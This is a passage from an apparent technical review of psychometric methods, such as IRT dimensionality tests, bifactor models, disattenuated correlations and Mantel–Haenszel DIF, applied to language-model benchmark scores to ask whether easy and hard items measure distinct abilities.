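| 1.00 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.95 | 5 | 22 | 6 |
| 0.90 | 26 | 62 | 10 |
| 0.85 | 68 | 91 | 17 |
| 0.80 | 95 | 99 | 28 |

Verhelst's alternative to the Martin-Löf test groups the combinations of easy-half and hard-half scores where most respondents should fall if there is only one ability, roughly those where the two scores agree. It then compares the expected number of respondents in that group with the observed number, which leaves one degree of freedom. In PISA, the international school assessment, reading and mathematics correlate at about 0.85 after correction for random error. With 1,000 respondents and 19 items, the Martin-Löf test would fail to distinguish two abilities that correlate that strongly about a third of the time.

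All these figures assume that every item is in the correct half. With four of the 19 items in the wrong half, Verhelst's alternative detected less than splitting respondents by one item did. Since difficulty is continuous, items near the boundary are easy to misplace. Leaving out items of middling difficulty reduces this risk but widens the gap between the halves, so fewer models have informative scores on both.

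### Splitting respondents instead of items

Andersen's test, another likelihood-ratio test of the Rasch model, divides the respondents into groups and checks whether the items have the same difficulties in each group. WU Vienna's course slides, *Testing the Rasch Model*, present the Martin-Löf test as a similar idea applied to items. The Martin-Löf test's hypothesis, according to *An Unconditional Likelihood Ratio for Testing Item Homogeneity in the Rasch Model*, is that each respondent's ability is the same in every set of items, apart from a constant shift.

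The two tests can give different answers. Suppose the easy items depend on one ability and the hard items on another, and an analyst uses Andersen's test to compare respondents with high and low total scores. The high scorers usually have more of both abilities, so both halves may be easier for them by about the same amount. The items' relative difficulties then hardly change, and the test detects no problem. Verhelst gives a similar warning about dividing respondents by a score that draws equally on both abilities. Dividing them by their answer to a single item avoids this problem, because the item depends on only one of the abilities, but such a test detects little, as the last column of the table shows. Andersen's test is better suited to checking whether items behave differently for different groups of models.

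### DIMTEST

DIMTEST, developed by the statistician William Stout, tests for "essential unidimensionality", which means that one dominant ability explains the answers and any remaining correlations between items are small on average. It does not assume the Rasch model or any other particular curve relating ability to the chance of a correct answer.

In the version that Nandakumar and Stout refined, the analyst first picks a small set of items that may measure something different, up to about a quarter of the test. A second set of the same size, matched in difficulty, comes from the remaining items. All the other items serve to group respondents by score, and the procedure drops groups of fewer than 20. Within a group, respondents should have nearly the same ability, so their answers to different items should be almost unrelated. If they are unrelated, the variance of the scores on the first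 set equals the sum of p(1 − p) over its items, where p is the share of the group that solves an item. Any excess variance comes from correlations between items. The analyst standardises the excess and combines it across groups to obtain T₁, does the same for the matched set to obtain T₂, and calculates

T = (T₁ − T₂) / √2

The matched set is meant to correct a bias. Respondents with the same score still differ somewhat in ability, so their answers correlate even if the test measures only one ability. The bias is worse when the items in the first set are alike in difficulty. A matched set should have about the same bias, so subtracting T₂ should remove it.

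This correction doesn't work for comparing easy and hard items. If all hard items depend on a second ability, a matched set of equally hard items depends on it too, so the subtraction removes the effect the analyst is looking for. *Sample Size and Test Length Minima for DIMTEST* (Fay, 2012) describes a newer version that avoids this problem. It has no matched set and instead subtracts the statistic's average across datasets simulated with only one ability. The developers changed the method partly because matched sets had removed too little bias when the tested items were similar in difficulty.

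Guessing can mislead DIMTEST as well. Nandakumar and Stout simulated a one-ability test based on the most discriminating items of an SAT vocabulary test. With guessing and 2,000 examinees, the original procedure wrongly rejected the hypothesis of a single ability in 58 of 100 trials. Factor analysis tended to choose the easiest items for the first set, and the matched set took the next easiest. This left mostly hard items for grouping examinees by score, and weak examinees' scores on hard items depend heavily on luck. A revised procedure that kept some easy items for the grouping, and made two smaller changes, cut the false rejections to seven.

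The same error would occur if an analyst tested the easy half and grouped models by their scores on the hard half. It is better to test the hard half and group models by their scores on the easy half. Even then, strong models of different ability fall into the same group if they all score close to 100% on the easy items. The simulated datasets therefore have to reproduce both the guessing and the ceiling. The analyst also needs to choose the guessing rate carefully, since *A Note on Specifying the Guessing Parameter in ATFIND and DIMTEST* (2013) reports that entering higher values produced more false rejections.

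Linacre (1994) objects in *A DIMTEST diminuendo* that the result depends on which items the analyst picks, and that someone who can already identify a test's dimensions has little need for a test to find them. This matters less here, because the hypothesis determines which items to pick. The need for many respondents is a more serious obstacle. Fay cites earlier recommendations of at least 750 examinees and 25 items, though these were for the older version. One hundred models can fill at most five groups of 20, and each group would include models of quite different ability.

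### One ability or two correlated abilities

A confirmatory two-ability IRT model estimates how strongly the abilities for easy and hard items are correlated, whereas the tests described so far only indicate whether to reject a single ability. Each respondent has an ability θ_E for easy items and an ability θ_H for hard items, and the analyst decides in advance which items depend on which. Every item keeps the three-parameter formula, with θ_E or θ_H in place of θ. Each ability has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 across respondents, and ρ is the correlation between them. If ρ is 1, the two abilities are identical and the model reduces to the ordinary one-ability model. The formula already accounts for difficulty and guessing, so neither should appear as an extra ability if the item curves have roughly the right shape.

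The two-ability model has an extra number for each respondent, so it can better fit the answers used to estimate it even if the second ability is not real. Comparing the models on hidden answers is fairer. Paquin and Jain hid a random 5% of all answers, fitted both models to the rest, and scored each model by adding up the logarithms of the probabilities it gave to the hidden answers. The model with the higher total predicts better.

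A more traditional method uses a likelihood-ratio test to compare how well the two models fit the same data. In the simulations in *Performance of the likelihood ratio difference (G2 Diff) test for detecting unidimensionality* (2014), sample size and test length had a large effect on how well the method identified the right number of dimensions. The estimate of ρ also tends to be too low when the true value is at or near 1, because random error cannot push it above 1. The analyst can see how far below 1 the estimate usually falls by fitting the two-ability model to simulated one-ability data.

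### The bifactor model

A bifactor model divides what the items have in common into a general ability and specific factors. Each item depends on the general ability θ_G and on one specific factor θ_S, which is shared only within its half and is uncorrelated with the general ability. Without guessing, the log-odds of a correct answer are

gθ_G + sθ_S − d

where g and s are the item's loadings on the two factors and d is a constant that is larger for harder items.

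With only two halves, the data often aren't enough to separate the general ability from a specific factor for each half. A simple solution is to give a specific factor only to the hard items. The general ability is then whatever the easy items measure, and the specific factor is what the hard items share beyond that. If the correlation in the two-ability model is 0.97, the specific factor accounts for 1 − 0.97², or about 6%, of what the hard items have in common.

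The bifactor model can also help identify the source of a second factor, because it gives each hard item its own specific loading. If the large loadings belong mostly to a few geometry problems, the factor probably reflects geometry rather than difficulty in general. However, the extra loadings make the model flexible enough to fit noise, so the analyst should also test it on hidden answers.

### Correcting a correlation for unreliability

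There is a simpler check that requires only scores. Random error in either score lowers the correlation between them, and the analyst can correct for this by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities:

corrected correlation = r_EH / √(r_E r_H)

The reliability of a score is the share of its variance that does not come from random error. To estimate it for the easy half and the hard half, the analyst can split each half at random into two equal parts and correlate the scores on those parts. If that correlation is r, the reliability of the whole half is 2r / (1 + r). Psychometricians call the correlation between the easy and hard halves, once corrected for unreliability, a disattenuated correlation.

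Suppose easy and hard scores correlate at 0.80, with reliabilities of 0.85 and 0.80. The corrected correlation is 0.80 / √(0.85 × 0.80) = 0.80 / 0.825, or 0.97. In another pool of models, the observed correlation is 0.55. Most of these models are near the ceiling on the easy half, so its reliability is 0.40, while the reliability of the hard half is still 0.80. The corrected correlation is 0.55 / √(0.40 × 0.80) = 0.55 / 0.566, or 0.97 again. Without the correction, the second pool would seem to provide much stronger evidence for two abilities.

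The first result is more certain than the second. With 100 unrelated models and reliabilities that are known exactly, the 95% interval is about 0.87 to 1.04 in the first pool and 0.70 to 1.19 in the second. (Corrected correlations can exceed 1 because of sampling error.) Errors in the reliability also matter more in the second pool. If the reliability of the easy half were 0.50 instead of 0.40, the corrected correlation would be 0.87, and if it were 0.30, the correlation would be 1.12.

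Paquin and Jain used this kind of correction to check their two-ability model, whose intervals they considered too narrow. They repeated it over 200 random splits of the items, with equal numbers on each side. The variation between splits reflects the choice of items but doesn't show how much the result would change with different models.

The correction removes the effect of noise but not of curved relationships. Suppose the Rasch model holds with a single ability that has a standard deviation of 1, and the difficulties are −2 for all the easy items and 2 for all the hard ones. The average scores are then 84% and 16%. Even with no random error, the percentages correlate at only 0.73 because the relationship between them is curved, which is also why linear factor analysis produces a difficulty factor. Someone who corrected the correlation between percentages would get about 0.73 and might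 wrongly conclude that there are two abilities.

Converting each percentage p to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), solves the problem in this example because both scores then rise in a straight line with ability. But the conversion does not work for scores of exactly 0% or 100%. The two-ability IRT model can use such scores and should provide the main estimate, especially when the halves differ widely in difficulty.

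### Language models as respondents

Psychometric tests usually treat respondents as independent, but many language models are versions of one another. The 1,000 models in Paquin and Jain's data included only 869 distinct checkpoints (saved versions of a model) and 50 combinations of base family and size. They consider this overlap harmless for estimating item properties, but warn that it inflates any quantity obtained by counting models.

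Having fewer independent models can greatly increase uncertainty. If an analyst could observe both abilities without error and found a correlation of 0.97, the 95% interval would run from 0.966 to 0.973 with 1,000 independent models, but from 0.947 to 0.983 with only 50. To get a realistic interval, the analyst can repeatedly draw whole model families at random, with replacement, and redo the full analysis each time. Predicting answers from hidden families is also a stricter test than predicting scattered hidden answers. The analyst estimates item properties from the other families, uses some of a hidden model's answers to estimate its two abilities, and predicts the rest.

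Often only a few models have informative scores on both halves. If both halves measure a single ability and differ in difficulty by 4.3 units, as in the earlier example, a model that scores between 10% and 90% on the hard items should score between 89% and 99.8% on the easy ones. On 100 easy items, the best of these models would usually make no mistakes. On 1,000, it would make about two and the weakest would make about 109, which is enough to tell them apart. The easy half therefore needs many more items than the hard half.

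The number of AI models also limits the choice of method. Hardy and colleagues repeatedly drew samples of 50 respondents and 200 items from benchmark data, and they warn that many model-based procedures can become unstable at that size. With so few AI models, a Rasch model with two correlated abilities may work better than one that also estimates a discrimination and a guessing floor for each item.

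### How high the correlation needs to be

The null hypothesis of a significance test here is that ρ is exactly 1. This is almost never true of two different sets of real items, so a large enough dataset will lead to rejection. In Paquin and Jain's comparison of science and non-science items, which had 703,696 hidden answers, the two-ability model's advantage on those answers was 8.2 times its standard error, even though the model raised the typical probability of the actual answer by a factor of only about 1.0003. With a small dataset, a test may fail to distinguish abilities as different as reading and mathematics.

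It is more useful to work out what a given correlation means for predictions. The figures in the next table hold if the analyst knows each model's easy ability exactly, easy and hard ability are both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the hard items follow the Rasch model. The last column is for models whose easy ability predicts a hard score of 50%.

| Correlation | Chance that the better of two random models on easy items is the worse on hard items | Range of hard scores for about two-thirds of models |
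|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 5% | 46–54% |
| 0.97 | 8% | 44–56% |
| 0.95 | 10% | 42–58% |
| 0.90 | 14% | 39–61% |
| 0.85 | 18% | 37–63% |

The right threshold depends on the use. For a rough ranking of a varied pool of models, 0.95 may be enough. If a developer needs to know one model's hard score to within five points, even 0.97 is too low in this example. The test is conclusive only if the whole interval lies above or below the threshold. With a threshold of 0.95, a correlation of 0.97 from 1,000 independent models would be high enough, but the same estimate from 50 would be inconclusive because its interval starts at 0.947.

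The correlation also depends on how varied the models are. Those in Paquin and Jain's data ranged from 3.2 million to more than 180 billion parameters, and a range that wide tends to raise correlations. Suppose the correlation is 0.97 in a broad pool, and an analyst then looks only at leading models, whose ability on easy items has 30% of the original spread. If ability on easy items still predicts ability on hard items with the same error, the correlation falls to 0.77. Analysts should therefore report the prediction error along with the correlation, and calculate both for the kind of model they want to make predictions about.

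## How many abilities language models' answers reveal

One factor accounts for most of the differences between language models on the benchmarks researchers have analysed. Researchers disagree about how much structure remains, and difficulty, guessing or answer format could explain several of the extra factors they report. None of the studies discussed here estimates the correlation between an ability for easy items and an ability for hard ones, so their evidence on it is indirect.

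### One dominant factor

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) factor-analysed the scores of 156 language models on ten widely used benchmarks. Parallel analysis indicated a single factor, which accounted for 75% of the variance. Every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on this factor, which alone implies a correlation of at least 0.58 between any two benchmarks.

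The result is strong evidence for a large first factor but weaker evidence that there is no second one. Ten standardised benchmarks have ten units of variance, and the first factor explained about 7.5 of them. In the common version of parallel analysis, which uses principal components, a second factor would have needed to explain about 1.3 units to be counted, more than half of what remained. The method would therefore probably miss a modest second ability shared by three or four benchmarks.

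Haznitrama and colleagues also gave ten language models three tests adapted from neuropsychology. The models' average scores on these tests correlated at 0.86 with their averages on standard benchmarks. One of the three tests, a set of Raven's-style matrices shown as images, correlated with the benchmark average at only 0.09. With ten models, the 95% interval for that correlation runs from about −0.57 to 0.68, so it is weak evidence of a separate visual ability.

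The two leaderboards that the company Hugging Face ran for openly downloadable models provide larger samples. In *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*, Federiakin (2025) fitted a one-factor model to each. The older leaderboard had 3,792 language models and six benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks had loadings above 0.9, GSM8K had 0.74, and TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, had 0.65.

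One factor did not fit the data well, even though the loadings were high. Federiakin measured the fit with RMSEA, which summarises the mismatch between the observed and predicted covariances. Values below 0.05 count as good and values of 0.08 or more as poor, and the one-factor model scored 0.304. MMLU and GSM8K correlated more than the factor predicted, which Federiakin attributes to the mathematics and science questions in MMLU. HellaSwag and TruthfulQA correlated less than predicted. Allowing for both exceptions reduced the RMSEA only to 0.209.

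Part of this misfit may arise because the relationship between ability and score is curved. The intercepts Federiakin reports for the older leaderboard are average percentages, about 74 for HellaSwag and 30 for GSM8K, so the analysis seems to have fitted straight lines to percentage scores. When benchmarks differ this much in difficulty, fitting straight lines can produce extra correlations even if there is only one ability.

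The newer leaderboard has 1,543 language models and six harder benchmarks. Federiakin converted its scores to log-odds. The next table gives the results after a correction for guessing on four of the benchmarks. The typical scores in the table are the average log-odds converted back to percentages.

| Benchmark | Content | Typical score | Loading |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following explicit instructions | 40% | 0.59 |
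| BIG-Bench Hard | Mixed reasoning tasks | 21% | 0.97 |
| MMLU-Pro | Harder version of MMLU | 18% | 0.96 |
| MuSR | Reasoning over long stories | 8% | 0.55 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 2% | 0.65 |
| MATH, level 5 | Hardest competition problems | 2% | 0.57 |

The three benchmarks with typical scores below 10% all have low loadings. They may draw on different abilities, but a floor effect could also explain the pattern. When most language models score close to zero, a few lucky or unlucky answers can change the log-odds a lot, and this noise lowers the loading. A floor effect can't explain IFEval's low loading, which more likely reflects its unusual content.

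The one-factor model fitted these data better, with an RMSEA of 0.092. Federiakin needed four extra correlations between benchmarks to lower the RMSEA to 0.052. Without the correction for guessing, the model had needed a different set, including a correlation of 0.21 between MATH and MMLU-Pro that was unnecessary after the correction. At least some of the structure beyond the first factor therefore depends on how the analyst treats guessing.

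### Analyses with more than one factor

Federiakin cites an analysis by Burnell and colleagues that found three factors: reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, found eight factors in the scores of 60 language models on 44 tasks. They gave the factors names such as "General NLU" (natural language understanding), "Domain QA" (specialist question answering) and "Grad-level reasoning".

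To choose the number of factors, they kept those with eigenvalues above 1, the rule that turned one ability into two factors in the four-item example, and required the factors together to account for 85% of the variance. The eigenvalue rule is especially likely to keep too many factors when there are almost as many tasks as language models. Suppose a single ability accounts for half the variance of each of the 44 tasks and the rest is unrelated noise. With 60 language models, the standard formula for the eigenvalues of random data predicts that about eight eigenvalues will exceed 1.

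But noise probably isn't the full explanation. In this example, the eight factors would account for only about 70% of the variance. Maimon and colleagues also repeated their analysis five times, each time leaving out a random 30% of the language models. All eight factors reappeared, rotated by less than 14 degrees. Factors that came from noise alone would probably have rotated much more.

Stable factors can still reflect difficulty. The General NLU factor includes MRPC, in which a model decides whether two news sentences are paraphrases, and Contract-NLI, which is about legal contracts. Models score highly on both tasks, and Maimon and colleagues suggest that the tasks group together because of their "relative simplicity", despite their different subjects. This may therefore be a difficulty factor, and comparing it with results from data simulated with a single ability could show whether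 it is more than an artefact.

*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a smaller second factor. Its publisher, Epoch AI, is a research group that tracks AI progress and combines 39 benchmarks into a single index of capability. The group applied principal component analysis, a relative of factor analysis, to the data behind the index. The first component accounted for about half the variance and had positive weights on all the benchmarks listed. The second was only borderline significant in a parallel analysis, and the rest looked like noise.

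The second component had positive weights on tests in which a model operates a computer or carries out office tasks. Its weights were negative on two vision tests and on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of advanced mathematics. The five language models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, so the component is named "Claudiness" in the analysis. It seems to reflect Anthropic's choice to concentrate on coding and other work that models carry out as agents.

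Developers and evaluators rarely test a model on every benchmark, so Epoch AI estimated each missing score from the five most similar models. These estimates may make the table look more orderly than it would if every score were real.

### What the dominant factor might be

Language models may have one dominant ability because they all learn in a similar way. Hardy and colleagues hypothesise that training to predict internet text affects performance across benchmarks more than any later training. If so, improving that ability should help with many tasks.

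Epoch AI contrasts two explanations. In what it calls the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so raising it improves the model at everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and developers have to work on each one, but they improve them all because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

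Differences in developers' budgets alone could produce such scores. If mathematics and coding were entirely separate skills, but 75% of the variance in each came from the developer's budget, scores on the two would correlate at 0.75. That is about as strong as the correlation between two benchmarks with typical loadings in the analysis by Haznitrama and colleagues.

Epoch AI regards Claudiness as a small piece of evidence for the contingent world, because Claude's strength at agentic coding did not make it exceptional at advanced mathematics. It finds stronger evidence in the large sums developers spend on specialised training data, though it notes that this data might also improve performance on other tasks.

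### Science and non-science questions in MMLU

A benchmark's total score doesn't show differences between items. Paquin and Jain analysed 1,000 open models' answers to individual MMLU questions. MMLU's designers classified 19 subjects, with 3,153 questions, as STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics) and the other 38, with 10,889 questions, as non-STEM. Paquin and Jain expected STEM questions to require more reasoning and the others more recall of facts. They acknowledge exceptions, such as college biology, which requires a lot of recall, and formal logic, which is classified as non-STEM.

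In the two-ability model, STEM and non-STEM ability correlated at 0.965, with almost no probability that the correlation was above 0.99. A check using scores corrected for unreliability gave a correlation of 0.977. The two-ability model predicted hidden answers slightly better.

The abilities are therefore probably not identical. Even if the 1,000 models provided only as much information as 50 independent ones, the 95% interval around 0.965 would be about 0.94 to 0.98.

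The difference is small in practice. For 83.5% of the models, standardised STEM and non-STEM abilities differed by at most a quarter of a standard deviation. The exceptions were mostly models trained for reasoning, such as Qwen2-72B, whose STEM ability was 0.88 standard deviations higher than its non-STEM ability. Paquin and Jain conclude that MMLU mixes separable abilities, but for most of these models a single score loses little information.

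This analysis divides the questions by subject, not difficulty. Both groups contain easy and hard questions, so the correlation of 0.965 between them does not measure how strongly ability on easy questions correlates with ability on hard ones. The correlation between easy and hard questions could be higher than 0.965, because they can come from the same subjects, or lower, if hard questions require something that easy ones in any subject do not.

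An analyst could use the same data to test whether easy and hard questions measure different abilities. Paquin and Jain estimated question difficulties separately from 99 early models and from 606 recent ones, and the two sets of estimates correlated at 0.83. The analyst could use the early models' estimates to divide the questions into an easy half and a hard half, then fit the two-ability model to the recent models' answers, though some recent models may descend from the early ones.

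### Whether the same features make both groups hard

Two groups of questions can test nearly the same ability and still be hard for different reasons. Paquin and Jain measured nine features of each question's wording, including sentence structure, the rarity of its words and the share of words that belong to names. One feature, which they call reasoning depth, is the length of the longest chain of linked operations in the text, with extra weight for certain words, such as those that introduce conditions. They used regression to predict each question's difficulty from the nine features.

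On questions left out of the fitting, the features explained only 7.3% of the variance in difficulty within STEM and 3.6% outside it. A question's subject alone explained about 13.5% across the whole benchmark. A ridge regression on a neural network's encoding of the full question and its options did no better, at 12.7%, so these methods could recover little of a question's difficulty from its text.

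Paquin and Jain also tested whether the nine features have the same effects in both groups. When they treated every question as independent, they rejected equal effects (p = 2.3 × 10⁻²⁵), but a resampling method that allowed for the similarity of questions within a subject gave p = 0.060. Only one difference remained significant after all the corrections. In STEM, a question with a share of names one standard deviation higher was 0.14 standard deviations harder, while outside STEM the share of names made no difference.

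Paquin and Jain interpret names in STEM questions as extra conditions that a model must track, and names in other questions as cues that help it recall facts. This is plausible, but their regression did not test it. The measure of reasoning depth is also uncertain. On GSM8K it correlated weakly with the number of calculation steps (0.16 after controlling for length), and on the MATH benchmark it did not follow human difficulty ratings after they controlled for length.

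### How a guessing floor imitates a difference between models

Paquin and Jain also asked whether deeper reasoning hurts strong models more than weak ones. For each model, they estimated the slope of the log-odds of a correct answer against the reasoning depth of STEM questions. This slope correlated with ability at −0.77, which seemed to mean that strong models deteriorate much faster than weak ones as depth increases.

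Guessing can produce most of this pattern. Suppose a strong model knows the answer to 50% of shallow questions and 25% of deep ones, and guesses among four options otherwise. It scores 62.5% and 43.8%, a drop of 0.76 in log-odds. A weak model whose log-odds of knowing the answer fall by the same amount as the strong model's might know 10% of the shallow questions and 3.6% of the deep ones. It scores 32.5% and 27.7%, a drop of only 0.23. The weak model looks more robust because its score is already close to the 25% expected from guessing.

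To measure this effect, Paquin and Jain fitted a three-parameter IRT model with a guessing floor of 25% to the STEM answers. They used it to simulate answers in which depth had no special effect on strong models, and repeated the analysis on the simulated data.

| Models included | Observed correlation | Correlation in simulated data |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | −0.772 | −0.899 |
| Without the weakest quarter | −0.512 | −0.355 |
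| Without the weakest half | −0.397 | −0.119 |

Across all the models, the guessing floor alone produced a stronger correlation than Paquin and Jain observed. It accounted for 69% of the observed correlation when the weakest quarter of models was excluded, and 30% when the weakest half was excluded, which left few models scoring near the floor.

They then estimated the effect within an IRT model that included the guessing floor:

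log-odds of knowing the answer = a(θ − b) + (γ₀ + γ₁θ)W

Here W is the question's reasoning depth in standard deviations, γ₀ is the effect of depth on a model of average ability, and γ₁ is the change in that effect for each additional unit of ability. The estimates were −0.300 for γ₀ and −0.086 for γ₁. A model has a 62.5% chance of correctly answering a question of average depth whose difficulty matches the model's ability. If the question is one standard deviation deeper, the chance falls to 56.9% for a model of average ability and to 55.4% for a model one unit above average.

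A small effect therefore remained, in the same direction as in the original analysis. The estimate covers only STEM questions, and Paquin and Jain warn that its interval is probably too narrow. Any comparison of how far strong and weak models' scores fall from easy to hard multiple-choice items needs the same kind of simulation, because the floor makes the strong models' decline look steeper even when it is not.

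### Hard items on which scores fall before they rise

Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, did divide items by difficulty, but they studied how scores change with a model's size and training, not how many abilities the items measure. They sorted MMLU's questions into ten groups and compared 56 language models that had used increasing amounts of computation in training. In place of right and wrong answers, they used the score

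−(1 − p)²

where p is the probability that the model assigns to the correct option. Complete confidence in the correct option gives 0, and equal probabilities for four options give −0.56.

As training computation grew, scores on hard questions fell and then rose, while scores on easy questions rose, fell and rose again. The two trends roughly cancelled out among smaller models, which Wu and Lo suggest is why overall accuracy can stay flat for a long time and then rise sharply. They found the pattern to varying degrees on six benchmarks.

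One proposed explanation for the early decline on hard questions is that a model first learns a simpler task that leads it to a wrong answer. One of the hard questions asks where heat "doesn't flow from" according to the second law of thermodynamics. A model that ignores the negation will choose the opposite of the correct option. On average, the smaller models gave the correct option a probability of 0.18, which is less than chance. They gave 0.29 to the option a model would choose if it ignored the negation, but also 0.29 to another wrong option, so ignoring the negation probably doesn't fully explain their errors.

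The way Wu and Lo grouped the questions may have exaggerated the trends. They defined a question's difficulty by the average score of the smaller models, then plotted the early trends of those same models. If the smallest models spread their probabilities almost evenly, they score about −0.56 on every question, so which questions count as hard depends on the scores of the somewhat larger ones. The hardest group will then tend to contain questions on which scores happened to fall with size, and the easiest group those on which scores happened to rise. Grouping the questions by other models' answers would avoid this problem.

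A real decline of this kind would violate an assumption shared by nearly all the methods described so far, that more ability never lowers the chance of success. Easy and hard scores would correlate negatively among small models and positively among larger ones. An analysis that pools all the models could then find a second factor even if they differ in only one ability, because the chance of success on hard items would fall and then rise as ability increases. Analysts can check for this by plotting hard scores against ability estimated from easy items before they fit any factors.

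The pattern Wu and Lo describe mostly concerns models too small to have reached the sharp rise in accuracy, so it may matter less for current leading models on the same questions. Newer and harder items could still contain traps that mislead stronger models.

### Answer format as an extra dimension

The way a test records answers can also produce an extra factor. In Luo and colleagues' maps of BIG-Bench Hard, described earlier, items with the answer "Yes" separated from those with the answer "No". Another task in that benchmark, Web of Lies, asks whether a person is telling the truth, given statements about who lies. One model, BgGPT, answered all 122 "Yes" items correctly and none of the 128 "No" items. Hebrew-Gemma did the reverse. Their total scores are nearly the same, at 48.8% and 51.2%, but neither pattern is evidence of reasoning.

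If the easy half of such a test contained mostly "Yes" items and the hard half mostly "No" items, easy and hard performance would appear almost unrelated in a two-ability model. Keeping the proportion of "Yes" items the same in both halves prevents this.

Luo and colleagues estimated how much better or worse each language model does on items with each correct answer, and added these effects to their statistical model. They measured how often neighbouring items on the map shared a correct answer, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement. For yes-or-no items, adding the effects lowered agreement from 0.96 to 0.37, and letting each language model's effects vary by task lowered it to 0.11.

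Answer effects did not explain all the remaining structure. In a separate analysis of 100 language models, Luo and colleagues predicted hidden answers with and without the map, allowing for task and correct answer both times. The map raised the typical probability of the actual answer from about 70% to 72%. That is far more than the gain from a second ability in Paquin and Jain's data, but the two are not directly comparable. Luo and colleagues' statistical model has no discrimination parameter, so part of the gain may come from some items separating strong and weak models more sharply than others.

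Removing the estimated answer effects from the scores can change rankings a great deal. A small Phi model and a DeepSeek model differed by only 14 correct answers out of 5,761, but on 2,158 items only one of them answered correctly. After the adjustment, the Phi model fell from 396th to 814th place and the DeepSeek model rose from 344th to 97th.

The adjusted rankings are not necessarily more accurate. In a separate experiment, Luo and colleagues tested 17 models on items from four benchmarks and scored each model both by the probability of an option's label, such as "B", and by the probability of its text. The two rankings correlated at 0.98 before the adjustment for label effects and at 0.88 after it. An answer effect can include real differences in content as well as response habits, so changing the answer format and retesting the models is safer than relying on a statistical correction.

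### Differences among the best models

A pool that includes very weak and very strong models will produce a large common factor on almost any set of tests. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, and notes that benchmarks covering a wide range of release dates tend to have higher correlations. One such benchmark, METR's measure of the length of tasks that AI can complete, covers models released from 2019 (GPT-2 XL) to 2025 (Claude Opus 4.5), and nearly any test would rank those two in the same order.

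The first factor can be much weaker among leading models than in a broad pool, as can the correlation between easy and hard ability. Suppose this general factor accounts for 75% of the variance on each benchmark in a broad pool, the average that Haznitrama and colleagues found. An analyst then selects only leading models, among which the standard deviation of general ability is 30% of its original value, while everything else that affects scores varies as much as before. The general factor's variance falls from 0.75 to 0.09 × 0.75, or about 0.07, and the other variance stays at 0.25. The factor now accounts for only 21% of the variance, and the correlation between two benchmarks falls from 0.75 to 0.21.

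Most of the differences between these leading models would then come from specific skills and measurement error. For someone choosing between two of the best models, a second component such as Claudiness, which is minor in the full pool, could matter more than general ability.

Readers can also easily mistake noise at the top of a ranking for specific skills. Of the 50 models with the best overall MMLU scores in Paquin and Jain's data, 11 were not among the 50 best on STEM questions. This is weak evidence that STEM ability is distinct, because about 11 also dropped out when Paquin and Jain replaced the STEM questions with random sets of whole subjects. When they used random sets of individual questions, equal in size to the STEM set, an average of about seven dropped out. Even copies of the same model, with total scores within 0.1 percentage points of each other, differed by up to 23 places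 on STEM.

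## Items that favour some models over others of equal ability

Two language models can have almost the same total score and still answer different items correctly. Luo and colleagues give the example of OpenBuddy and Smaug, two 70-billion-parameter models that differ by seven correct answers out of 5,761 on BIG-Bench Hard. One does better on a task about the order of adjectives, the other on logic puzzles about three objects.

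Such differences may depend on a model's family. Many open models belong to a family, such as Llama or Qwen, whose members derive from the same developer's base models. If models of equal ability from different families have different chances of answering an item correctly, the item shows differential item functioning (DIF). DIF matters when comparing easy and hard items if it changes with difficulty, because two families that do equally well on easy items will then differ on hard ones.

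### The Mantel–Haenszel procedure

The traditional test for DIF compares each model only with others of similar ability. Nathan Mantel and William Haenszel devised the method for biostatistics in 1959, and Paul Holland and Dorothy Thayer later applied it to test items. For one item and two families, the analyst proceeds as follows:

1. Sort the models into bands by ability, usually their total score.
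2. In each band k, count the reference family's right answers (A) and wrong answers (B), and the other family's right answers (C) and wrong answers (D).
3. Combine the bands into a common odds ratio, α = Σ(AD/N) / Σ(BC/N), where N is the number of models in the band.
4. Convert the result to the delta scale, Δ = −2.35 ln α.

The notation follows *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026). The delta scale comes from Educational Testing Service (ETS), an American testing organisation. A negative delta means the item favours the reference family.

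Suppose 400 models answer an item, with these results:

| Ability band | Reference family, right | Reference family, wrong | Other family, right | Other family, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 40 | 60 | 25 | 75 |
| Upper | 80 | 20 | 67 | 33 |

The numerator is 40 × 75 / 200 + 80 × 33 / 200 = 28.2, and the denominator is 60 × 25 / 200 + 20 × 67 / 200 = 14.2. The common odds ratio is therefore 1.99, so the reference family has about twice the odds of success at the same ability. Delta is −1.61.

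ETS sorts items by differential item functioning (DIF) into categories A (negligible), B (moderate) and C (large), with boundaries at absolute deltas of 1 and 1.5. If a model from the reference family has a 50% chance on an item, an equally able model from the other family has about a 40% chance at a delta of −1 and about 35% at −1.5.

The categories also depend on statistical significance. In *Finding Words Associated with DIF* (Maeda and Lu, 2025), category B requires a delta significantly different from zero, and category C requires one significantly greater than 1 in absolute value. The delta of −1.61 is large enough for C, but its standard error is about 0.53, so it differs significantly from zero but not from −1, and the item belongs in category B. With the same percentages, it would take about 800 independent models to put the item in C.

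Testing every item in a large benchmark also produces many false alarms. If none of MMLU's 14,042 items had any DIF, about 700 would still show significant DIF at the 5% level. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), an audit of the safety benchmark HarmBench, deals with this by simulating datasets without DIF. It records the largest item statistic in each one and uses the 95th percentile of those values as its strictest cut-off.

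### DIF that changes with ability

In the worked item, the odds ratio is 2.00 in the lower band and 1.97 in the upper band, so the reference family has nearly the same advantage at both levels. Psychometricians call this uniform DIF. In non-uniform DIF, the advantage varies with ability and may even switch to the other family.

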